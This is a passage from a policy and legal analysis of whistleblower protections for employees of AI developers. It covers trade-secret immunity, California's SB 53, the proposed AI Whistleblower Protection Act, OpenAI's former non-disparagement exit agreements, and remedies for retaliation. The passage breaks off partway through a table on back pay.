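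The Act also protects an employee who discloses a trade secret in a court filing, as long as the filing is under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case if any filing that contains it is also under seal.

Employers must mention the immunity in any employee or contractor agreement that governs confidential information, or the agreement must refer to a policy on reporting violations. The penalty for leaving this out is mild. The company can still sue for ordinary damages, but it cannot recover extra damages or its legal fees from a person it didn't notify.

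### Dangers that break no law

Suppose a frontier developer with annual revenue below $500 million finds that its model gives expert help with a biological weapon, then releases the model without disclosing the finding publicly. SB 53 requires only larger developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so this company may not have broken any law. SB 53 would bar the company from punishing a covered employee who told the Attorney General about the danger, but the federal trade secret immunity would apply only if the employee suspected a violation of law. Without that immunity, the company could try to sue over the prompts and test data in the employee's report.

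The employee could reply that the lawsuit is itself retaliation. It is unclear whether a court would agree if the company had a reasonable trade-secret claim, and a California statute might not be able to block a claim under federal law. The older public-interest exception might help, but Congress created the immunity because that exception was uncertain.

SB 53 narrows this gap by adding rules for developers. The immunity covers suspected violations of state law as well as federal law, so it applies when an employee suspects that a developer has broken one of these rules. Blacking out part of a safety document without a good reason would probably count as a violation.

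Some of these reports would have qualified for immunity without SB 53. A company that misleads customers about its safety tests, whatever danger the tests concerned, may be breaking the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. So the evaluator in the cyberattack example has a good argument for immunity even if SB 53 does not cover the company's lie. SB 53 expands immunity most when a company breaks a promise or misses a deadline that no earlier law required it to meet.

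The immunity can also depend on how insiders describe what they know. An evaluator who tells an official "this model is dangerous, but I don't think the company has broken the law" has probably given up the immunity. A colleague who has the same test results but genuinely suspects a minor violation has a much better claim to it. Congress could remove this difference by extending the immunity to substantial and specific dangers. Ganz and Koch recommend a broader rule that would give every protected disclosure immunity from civil and criminal liability.

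### Employees who take documents

The first reported decision on the immunity involved the insurer Unum. Timothy Loftus had worked there since 1985 and was a director of disability insurance benefits. On 21 September 2016, Unum's lawyers interviewed him as part of an internal investigation into how it handled claims. Over the next eight days, cameras recorded him leaving the office with two boxes, a briefcase and shopping bags, at least one of them full of documents. He also took a company laptop, which he later returned. He gave the documents to his lawyer, who refused to return them, and Unum sued.

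Loftus asked the court to dismiss the case because of the immunity, but Judge Hillman refused in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (Hillman, 2016). The judge treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, so Loftus had to establish the facts behind it. At that stage the judge had to rely mainly on Unum's complaint, which did not show what Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of it to his lawyer or what else he might do with it. The judge also noted that Loftus had not filed a whistleblower lawsuit.

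The judge ordered Loftus to deliver the documents to the court by the next day, and told him and his lawyer to destroy all copies. Loftus could not give the documents to anyone else without the court's permission. The judge based this order on a separate claim for conversion, the wrongful taking of another's property, so he did not need to decide whether Unum was likely to win its trade secrets claim.

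Menell criticised the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argued that immunity should end a lawsuit at the start, whereas a defence only helps an employee win eventually. He thought that once an employee swears that they disclosed documents in confidence only to investigate a suspected violation, the employer should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. He also pointed out that whistleblower cases often begin before anyone files a lawsuit, and that the judge's order could stop Loftus from giving evidence to the government.

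Whether the immunity ends a lawsuit early or is only a defence matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to report. Suppose a company sues one in five of the insiders it identifies. A full defence costs $1 million, early dismissal costs $50,000, and the insider always wins but never recovers these costs. An identified insider's expected legal cost, T in the decision rule, is $200,000 if the immunity is only a defence and $10,000 if it ends the case early. With an 80% chance of identification, the difference adds $152,000 to the expected cost of reporting. These numbers are illustrative, and a court can make a company that sued in bad faith pay the employee's legal fees.

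Menell's reading fits the purpose of the immunity better than the judge's, but it fits the wording less well, because the statute protects whistleblowers from being "held" liable, not from being sued. His solution would also not have guaranteed that Loftus could keep the documents. Menell thought the conversion claim should have been dismissed along with the trade-secret claims, which had brought the case into federal court, but Unum could probably have refiled it in state court.

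Later rulings have not settled the question. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), the court dismissed a company's trade-secret claim against a former employee who had sued it for discrimination and given company documents to her lawyer. According to Trading Secrets' *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018), the company had offered no facts suggesting that she or her lawyer meant to show the documents to anyone else. The law blog concluded that the immunity is easier to invoke after suing. That helps little if an AI evaluator wants to warn an agency and has no reason to sue anyone.

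Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that the two courts may not have disagreed about the law. Loftus might have done better if he had filed an answer setting out his own account before asking for judgment.

*Argos v. Young* was less favourable to whistleblowers. Argos alleged that some of the documents its former employee had shared with his lawyer were irrelevant to his whistleblower claim, and the court read the immunity narrowly. An employee can rarely be sure which documents are relevant before a lawyer has read them. Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* warns that if an allegation like this is enough, the immunity will not spare whistleblowers the cost of defending retaliatory lawsuits.

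Courts are reasonably concerned about employees who take far more documents than they need. In a 2007 case under another whistleblower law, *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings*, a federal court wrote that the law did not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of proprietary documents. Loftus's documents may have included customers' private health information, which Unum had a duty to protect.

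An evaluator at an AI company seldom needs to copy the model weights or a whole shared drive to show that a model failed a test. The test report and the emails in which managers discussed it would be better evidence, and taking them would be much easier to defend. But the evaluator must already have permission to open them, because the trade-secret immunity for whistleblowers does not excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". A developer that restricts its files to a few people therefore also limits who can safely collect evidence.

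An evaluator could avoid much of this risk by taking nothing and telling officials which report to ask for. That works only if the agency has the power to demand the report and does so before the company destroys or changes it.

### Protecting reports to the government only

The usual compromise protects confidential reports to officials but not disclosures to the public. SB 53 and the Institute for Law & AI's hotline proposal are both versions of it. Wilson and colleagues believe that well-designed whistleblower protections can avoid violating trade secrets.

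The compromise deals well with the hiring argument because a rival learns nothing from a confidential report. It also reduces the danger of spreading harmful information if the office stores reports securely. Agencies already hold valuable commercial secrets. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews confidential manufacturing methods, and the Patent and Trademark Office keeps patent applications secret until it publishes them. If the government reveals a company's trade secrets, the company may be able to claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

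But if officials ignore a report, nobody else learns about the danger. Menell's article discusses whistleblowing when the intermediary is not trustworthy. An agency may lack experts or depend on the company's products. When a danger is legal, officials may believe the evaluator but have no power to make the company change anything. Customers, investors and legislators could put pressure on the company, but only if they knew about the danger. The compromise therefore works least well for the dangers that AI insiders complained about in the "Right to Warn" letter, many of which were legal.

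Allowing insiders to go public after a failed report would alert people to some dangers the agency missed, but it would also bring more false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports, of which 20 concern real dangers. It acts on 12 of those, wrongly closes the other 8 and correctly closes the 80 mistaken reports. If a quarter of the people with closed reports then go to the press, the public hears about two real dangers and 20 imaginary ones. A law could improve this ratio by protecting people only when the agency's response was inadequate, which would exclude most of the 80. The threat of publicity might also lead the agency to act on more of the real dangers.

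### Going public in the United States and Europe

Private-sector employees in the United States who go to the press usually have no legal protection. Boeing fired two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's internal controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, did not cover leaks to the media. An employee of an AI company who gives a journalist a trade secret also loses the 2016 immunity, which requires the disclosure to be made in confidence.

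Federal civil servants have more freedom to speak publicly, because the civil-service law protects public disclosures unless a statute specifically prohibits them or the information is classified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cancelling security missions on overnight flights.

The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects private-sector employees who go public, but only under certain conditions. A person can go public after reporting to the authorities, with or without an earlier internal report, if nobody took appropriate action in time. The authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. A person can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest,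 or that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because officials may be colluding with the company.

The Directive also makes it lawful to disclose a trade secret if the whistleblower meets its conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. The whistleblower is not liable for obtaining the information either, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An employee in Loftus's position would have had a stronger argument in Europe, though he would have had to explain why he needed so many documents. The EU's separate Trade Secrets Directive contains an exception for people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest.

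If an evaluator in Paris tells the AI Office that a company has ignored a systemic risk, and the office takes no appropriate action within three months, the evaluator may then tell a newspaper. An evaluator in San Francisco with the same evidence can write to another official but has no similar right to go to the press.

In July 2026, AIWI took two different positions on whether the United States should move towards the European approach. In its best-practice guide, Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure of grave or urgent dangers and of wrongdoing that nobody has addressed. They advise against such protection in the United States because it is "unprecedented" there. That word is too strong for American law in general, which protects civil servants, but it is roughly right for private employees.

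Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments to the AIWPA, also call public disclosure unprecedented but ask Congress to protect it anyway. Ganz and Koch are among the four authors. The amendment would protect an employee who goes public in any of these cases:

- the employee has reported through internal or external channels and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
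- the employee reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- the employee reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

It would not protect the disclosure of classified information. Gitau and colleagues argue that the law should reflect developers' own description of AI as an unprecedented and high-risk technology. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to burdensome regulation, because companies could innovate freely while insiders alert the public to any risks that appear. This depends on somebody being able to respond to the alert, which is harder to guarantee when there are few rules to enforce.

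Neither document explains the difference, but it may reflect their purposes, since one is a template for any American legislature and the other tries to improve a particular bill.

The proposed amendment is broader than the European Directive. It appears to let an employee go public after telling only a manager, whereas the Directive normally requires a report to the authorities first. Its exception for expected retaliation could also cover a large share of cases, because retaliation is common. Excluding classified information would do little to prevent the spread of dangerous knowledge, since a private company's test prompts are usually not classified.

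Congress could answer most of these objections by requiring employees to report to an official before going public, except in an emergency, and by protecting them when they publish a warning but not when they publish instructions for exploiting the danger. It would also need to change the 2016 immunity, which none of the proposed amendments does. Otherwise, an employee who went public could be protected from dismissal under the AIWPA and still face a trade-secret lawsuit.

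## Contracts that keep employees silent

A contract can stop an employee from sharing opinions and publicly known facts, as well as trade secrets. When they join a company, employees usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids sharing confidential information. When they leave, they may have to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

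Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that contained both promises. On 17 May, Vox reported that the agreement banned criticism of the company indefinitely, and that people who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. According to AIWI, the agreement also forbade signers to reveal that it existed. This helps explain why the threat to equity, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon dated to 2019, stayed unknown for so long. The public learned of it largely because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

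Kokotajlo stood to lose equity worth about $1.7–2 million, which he estimated was roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

Most of his colleagues signed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. California requires employers to allow at least five business days for legal advice on a separation agreement, so a week was close to the minimum. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that refusing to sign could affect the employee's equity, and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

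After one former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat in new documents. Anyone who didn't sign would be shut out of future tender offers, which are share sales that the company arranges from time to time. Because OpenAI is private, these sales are usually the only way for its staff to turn shares into cash. OpenAI could then truthfully say it had never cancelled anyone's equity, while the former employee held shares that were very hard to sell.

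OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May and wrote that he had not known about the provision on cancelling equity. Vox then published documents that he had signed in April 2023 for the company that holds employees' equity. The documents let that company cancel the vested equity of anyone who failed to sign a release within 60 days, or of anyone OpenAI had dismissed. Altman's signature made his account harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he read the documents.

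On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from the promise, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. On tender offers, OpenAI told Vox only that it did not expect former employees' eligibility to change.

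### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the SEC. They followed this with a letter to its chair on 1 July, which the press obtained later that month. Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs* lists their main allegations:

- the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to the authorities;
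- employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The second point did little to address the complaint, because a company can allow criticism and still require staff to ask permission before they talk to a regulator.

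Five senators also questioned OpenAI. In its answer on 31 July, the company again promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. If OpenAI did require employees to get its consent, it would have a record of those who asked.

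The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint. It normally keeps its investigations confidential and often closes them without comment, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean it found nothing wrong.

### What developers changed afterwards

Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce existing ones. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, in which it acknowledges that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI warns that OpenAI's promise in the policy not to retaliate may not be legally binding.

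The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on whether they have stated that their contracts can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. In the January 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. These scores are based on what companies disclose, which may differ from what their employees have signed.

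In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind in Britain revealed that their contracts banned them for life from criticising the company. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it contained no exception for protected disclosures. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that an executive told staff on 30 October that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. The company also dropped the ban on criticism after employment for new hires, but left existing contracts unchanged.

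These changes mostly concern criticism, and developers still enforce confidentiality. In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, but didn't say what the information was. Neither SB 53 nor the AIWPA covers reports to a private organisation, even if they concern a serious danger.

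### Why an unenforceable clause still works

A court might well refuse to enforce a clause like OpenAI's against an employee who had warned the government. But the employee can't be sure of that in advance and, as with a trade-secret claim, may have to pay for a defence even if they win.

Suppose, for illustration, that an employee has $1.7 million of vested equity and thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will sue to enforce the clause. Defending the suit would cost $300,000, and the employee would have a 10% chance of losing the case and the equity. The expected cost of speaking is then 0.2 × ($300,000 + 0.1 × $1,700,000), or $94,000. If the law made the employee certain to win, the expected cost would still be $60,000, so reducing the chance of losing in court removes only part of the threat.

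Equity can make the employee's position worse, because the company controls the shares. OpenAI would not have needed to sue to cancel a critic's shares or shut the critic out of a tender offer, so the critic would have had to bring the lawsuit.

Research on non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival, suggests that contracts can deter employees even where they can't be enforced. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) analysed a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Workers with non-competes changed jobs less often, and were less likely to join a competitor when they did, even in states that don't enforce the clauses. They seemed to get about as many job offers as other workers, but often cited the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor. They were more likely to cite it if they expected a lawsuit.

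A survey like this can't fully separate the effect of the clause from other differences between workers who have one and workers who don't. A later experiment, reported in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, helps with this problem. Prescott and Starr told workers whether the law would enforce their non-competes. The information changed the workers' beliefs and how they expected to behave, but they still considered an unenforceable clause when deciding about new jobs.

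The effect may be weaker on AI insiders. They are well paid and can afford legal advice, and someone who thinks lives are at stake may care less about a contract than someone weighing a job offer. But non-disclosure agreements are valid for most purposes and fail only for certain reports, so employees will find their limits harder to predict than those of California's much simpler rule against non-competes. Insiders also usually lose no money by staying silent, so if a contract clause can make workers turn down higher pay, one could plausibly keep insiders quiet.

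Sayidali and colleagues cite more direct evidence than the non-compete studies, which don't measure whistleblowing. They say a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know the agreements can't be enforced.

### Banning the clause or declaring it void

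Lawmakers have dealt with these contracts in three ways: letting an agency punish employers who use a silencing clause, declaring the clause void, and barring employers from adopting it.

| Law or bill | What it does | Reports it covers | Can the company pay a penalty if nobody has tried to report? | Forced arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Forbids any action that impedes a report | To the SEC, about possible securities violations | Yes | Not its subject |
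| 18 U.S.C. § 1514A | Voids waivers of its protections | Fraud at listed companies | No | Barred |
| AIWPA | Voids waivers of its protections | Those the bill protects | Probably not | Barred |
| SB 53 | Forbids employers to adopt or enforce the clause | Those the Act protects from covered employees | Unclear | Not mentioned |

The SEC can penalize an employer under its rule even if the employer never enforces the clause. Foot Locker, a shoe retailer, let former employees talk to the SEC but required them to give up any whistleblower reward to get severance pay. The SEC acknowledged that it knew of no case in which the company had enforced the clause or a former employee had kept quiet because of it. It still found a violation (*In re Foot Locker*, 2026), and Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000. The OpenAI whistleblowers alleged the same kind of waiver.

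Foot Locker's fine came to $1,000 for each of the 148 agreements, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements. At Foot Locker's rate, 500 agreements would bring a fine of $500,000, which is less than a typical Anthropic engineer earns in a year. The SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities far more, $18 million, in January 2024, though over agreements with clients rather than employees. But the Foot Locker settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025, and a rule like this deters companies only to the extent that the SEC is willing to enforce it.

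The SEC has applied the rule to private companies, so the rule can cover AI developers that are not listed on a stock exchange. But a developer can comply by adding a sentence to its contracts that exempts reports to the SEC, and still forbid employees to tell California's Attorney General that a model helps people make biological weapons.

**Declaring the clause void.** Section 1514A, part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, provides that its rights and remedies "may not be waived by any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". The AIWPA's wording is almost the same. Bullock and Arnold think this clearly resolves the problem of non-disclosure agreements. It is a little less clear than that, because the bill creates a right not to suffer retaliation, and a company could argue that suing over a broken promise of confidentiality does not ask anyone to waive that right. A court would probably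 reject the argument, since accepting it would defeat the bill's purpose.

The bigger weakness is that a company loses nothing by writing a void clause, and some employees who don't know it is void will keep quiet. For more than 25 years, Britain has voided contract terms that prevent protected disclosures, yet Google DeepMind's lifetime ban was still in contracts there in 2026. One employee told the Washington Post that if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

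Kiefer (2025) argues in *Filling the A.I. Gap* that companies use non-disclosure agreements strategically to suppress dissent. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that cautious lawyers may just be writing the broadest agreements they can. A fine would discourage both kinds of company, and the SEC did not need to show that Foot Locker meant to silence anyone.

The spring 2025 draft of SB 53 barred employers from adopting any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented protected reports. The institute pointed out that this wording probably wouldn't cover an agreement negotiated with one employee, because such an agreement isn't a company policy. The enacted law adds "contract", according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*.

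SB 53 now stops contracts from blocking a covered employee's protected reports. This includes mutual nondisparagement agreements, like those OpenAI excluded when it released former employees from their nondisparagement terms. Employees who can get a company to promise something in return are probably more senior than most, and may know more about what its managers decided. Other employees must rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which still refers only to rules, regulations and policies.

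SB 53 may not cover every exit agreement. It doesn't mention former employees, so a company might argue that its ban does not apply to a person who signs after their last day. The Act's fines of up to $1 million are for failures involving large developers' safety documents, public statements and incident reports, so it is unclear what a company would pay for an unlawful clause that it never enforced.

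None of these laws would have protected Kokotajlo's freedom to criticise OpenAI in public. A developer could still ask departing staff to promise lifelong public silence, as long as it made the exceptions the laws require.

### Forced arbitration

Many American employment contracts require employees to take any future dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Employees bound by such a clause can still report a danger, but it affects how they can challenge retaliation. Arbitration can be faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. It is also usually private, so other insiders don't find out whether the law protected their colleague, and officials can't learn about a danger from public court filings.

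Section 1514A and the AIWPA both keep retaliation claims out of arbitration unless the employee agrees to it after the dispute begins. SB 53 does not address arbitration, and California probably could not have done much to limit it, because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and overrides state laws that single them out. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that would have stopped employers from requiring arbitration as a condition of employment. An evaluator with a strong claim under SB 53 may therefore have to argue it in private arbitration, and only Congress can reliably change that.

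### What the current bills leave open

In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the AIWPA, its version in the defence bill and the draft Great American AI Act share three gaps. The most important is that the bills address silencing clauses only after someone has spoken. Sayidali and colleagues say this does not protect employees who are still deciding whether to speak, who may fear a ruinous lawsuit even if the company would eventually lose. They want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and make merely imposing such a clause a violation.

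They overstate the problem slightly, because voiding a clause also reduces the risk for people who are still deciding whether to report, if they know it is void. But the fine they propose is a good remedy, and it would work best alongside the non-waiver rule. The fine gives companies a reason to remove the clause, and the non-waiver rule protects employees whose company leaves it in.

Sayidali and colleagues are also concerned about outside testers whom the developer doesn't pay, such as academics and volunteer red-teamers. A developer can silence these people without suing them, by suspending the accounts they use to test its models. Voiding contract terms would not help, because the company would only be withdrawing access. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off, but it is hard to tell those cases apart from ones in which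 the tester found something embarrassing.

The remaining gap concerns equity. The bills don't specify whether taking back vested shares counts as retaliation, and a court might treat the value of shares in a private company as too speculative to compensate. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks. Congress would also need to name exclusion from tender offers, since a company can exclude someone without taking back any shares.

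## Protection against retaliation and what it is worth

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer finds that a new model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The managers ignore the finding, so the evaluator sends the test report to the federal Justice Department. Two weeks later the company fires the evaluator, supposedly for missing deadlines. SB 53 forbids the firing if the real reason was the disclosure, and the AIWPA would too. How much the ban helps the evaluator depends on what they have to prove, how long the case takes and how much of the damage a court can repair.

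### Suing under SB 53

The evaluator can sue in a California court, unless their contract sends the dispute to arbitration. Complaining to the state's Labor Commissioner, whose staff investigate retaliation, would be cheaper. Such complaints must be filed within one year, though the commissioner can extend the deadline for good cause, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). But it is unclear whether the commissioner handles SB 53 claims. The Act refers to administrative proceedings, but the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* (June 2026), which lists the laws the commissioner enforces, does not include the Act's whistleblower section. The list does include Section 1102.5, which an evaluator who reported a violation of law could use instead.

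SB 53 sets no deadline for a lawsuit. California's general limit of three years for claims created by a statute probably applies.

In court, the evaluator must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the evaluator anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired the evaluator for the missed deadlines alone. That would meet a more-likely-than-not standard, but it is probably not clear and convincing evidence, so the company would lose.

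Section 1102.5 has the same test. Some courts made employees prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, until the California Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) summarises the ruling.

SB 53's best feature for a dismissed employee is early relief. Under the text published by FindLaw, the employee can ask for a temporary injunction, which could put them back in their job before trial. They need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal will frighten other covered employees, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. Colleagues may be more willing to report if they see a dismissed employee return to work within weeks than if they hear about a settlement years later.

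The Act lets the court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but it has no formula for damages. A court would probably award lost pay. The evaluator could also sue under the judge-made doctrine against dismissals that violate public policy, and seek damages for emotional distress.

Section 1102.5 also covers retaliation against people the employer believes have reported something or may do so, while SB 53 mentions only retaliation for disclosing. If a company fires an evaluator because it wrongly believes she wrote to the government, she may have no claim under SB 53.

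But section 1102.5 has an exception that SB 53 lacks. According to FindLaw's copy, the section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could argue that it fired the evaluator for sending out secret test prompts, not for reporting a violation. A court might read the exception narrowly, since otherwise an employer could escape the law by calling the evidence of its wrongdoing a trade secret.

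### Complaining under the AIWPA

Under the AIWPA, the evaluator would first have to complain to the Labor Department. The bill uses the procedure from a 2000 federal law protecting airline workers, which allows only 90 days after the retaliation to file a complaint. Gitau and colleagues list much longer limits of six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learns the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten years. Those limits apply to lawsuits, which an employee can bring only after complaining to the department. An evaluator who spends four months looking for a lawyer before complaining could therefore lose both the complaint and the lawsuit.

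OSHA would probably investigate the complaint. Either side could then ask for a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge, and appeal to the Labor Department's review board and then to a federal appeals court. OSHA (2025) describes these stages in its rules for the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which has nearly the same procedure. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the evaluator can move the case to a federal district court and ask for a jury, unless the evaluator caused the delay in bad faith.

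If the evaluator files a complaint a month after the dismissal, they can't sue in federal court until about seven months after it. By then, at a typical Anthropic engineer's pay, they would have lost around $320,000 in income.

The table compares the two routes. Some entries depend on other laws that SB 53 and the AIWPA rely on.

| Stage | SB 53 | AIWPA |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Lawsuit in a California court, or possibly a complaint to the Labor Commissioner | Complaint to the Labor Department |
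| Deadline | Probably three years for a lawsuit; one year for a complaint | 90 days |
| What the employee must show | The report was more likely than not a contributing factor | The same |
| What the employer must show | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The same |
| Move to federal court | Not part of the procedure | After 180 days without a final decision |
| Relief before a final decision | Temporary injunction | Preliminary order of reinstatement |
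| Remedies | Legal fees; damages not specified | Reinstatement with seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation, legal fees |

The AIWPA, as published by the U.S. Congress, applies these burdens of proof to complaints before the Labor Department but doesn't mention them in its rules for lawsuits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly applies them to both. A court would probably do the same under the AIWPA, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

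Under the airline procedure, OSHA must order preliminary relief if it finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, and the employer's objection does not suspend an order to reinstate the employee. Gitau and colleagues overlook this when they read the bill as giving relief only after the employee wins, and they want Congress to add early injunctions. An explicit power to grant injunctions would still help, because federal judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce OSHA's preliminary orders, and OSHA often misses the 60-day target for its investigations. Gitau and colleagues suggest copying a California provision under which the Labor Commissioner asks the court for the injunction. SB 53 would be a better model, because it lets employees ask for one themselves.

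### What counts as a contributing factor

The leading case on the contributing-factor test concerns Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. Securities rules required his research to be independent, and he told his manager that traders were pressing him to skew it. UBS fired him in February 2012 and said it was cutting costs. He won a jury trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

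In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but does not have to prove that anyone at the company bore a grudge. An evaluator at an AI developer would meet that test if a manager who liked them removed them from a project because their report had made the team uncomfortable. The case arose under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which takes its burdens of proof from the same airline law as the AIWPA, so the ruling would almost certainly guide AIWPA cases. California courts interpret their own statutes, but SB 53 also uses the phrase "contributing factor."

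In February 2025, after Murray had won in the Supreme Court, the appeals court overturned the verdict again. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray, and the appeals court thought this made the test too easy to meet. It ordered a new trial, 13 years after he lost his job. The legal test is favourable to employees, but it does not guarantee them a quick result.

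### A presumption of retaliation

Gitau and colleagues propose making the employee's case easier to prove. If an employer punished an employee within 90 days of a protected report, the court would presume that the report was the reason, and the employer would have to rebut that presumption. They take the idea from a California law, *Protected employee conduct* (California Legislature, 2023).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), an analysis of the bill, explains that within the 90-day period, an employee has to show only that the employer knew about the protected activity and then took action against them. The presumption of retaliation doesn't prevent justified dismissals. In the committee's example, an employer can still fire a worker it catches stealing the day after a complaint, because the theft rebuts the presumption.

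The California Chamber of Commerce and other employers objected to the presumption, arguing that courts already consider timing and that 90 days can be too long to suggest a connection. For example, an employer might give someone a pay rise after a report and then dismiss them for a new reason. The objection would be fair if the law treated timing as proof, but the employer could use the pay rise to rebut the presumption.

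A presumption that any dismissal within 90 days of a report is retaliation would always cover a safety evaluator who reports test failures every week. To rebut it, the company would need good records of poor performance, which most large employers keep anyway. The presumption would do little for someone who reported anonymously, because they would still have to prove that the company knew who they were. An employer could also avoid it by waiting until the 90 days had passed.

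It is unclear whether California's existing presumption covers reports under SB 53. The 2023 law names the chapter of the Labor Code that contains section 1102.5, but SB 53's labour provisions are in a new chapter, 5.1, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The 2023 law also refers to "any rights afforded" to employees, which the committee read as any right under the Labor Code. A dismissed evaluator would rely on that phrase, but the legislature could make this unnecessary by adding chapter 5.1 to the law's list.

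### Back pay for people paid in shares

Since equity makes up 44–57% of an Anthropic engineer's self-reported pay, the remedy depends heavily on whether a court counts equity as pay.

Suppose an evaluator earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for two years. The evaluator loses $1,114,000 if the shares keep their original value, and $2,228,000 if they triple in value by the time of the judgment.

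| Remedy | Amount if shares keep their value | Share of loss | Amount if shares triple | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay, cash only | $557,000 | 50% | $557,000 | 25% |
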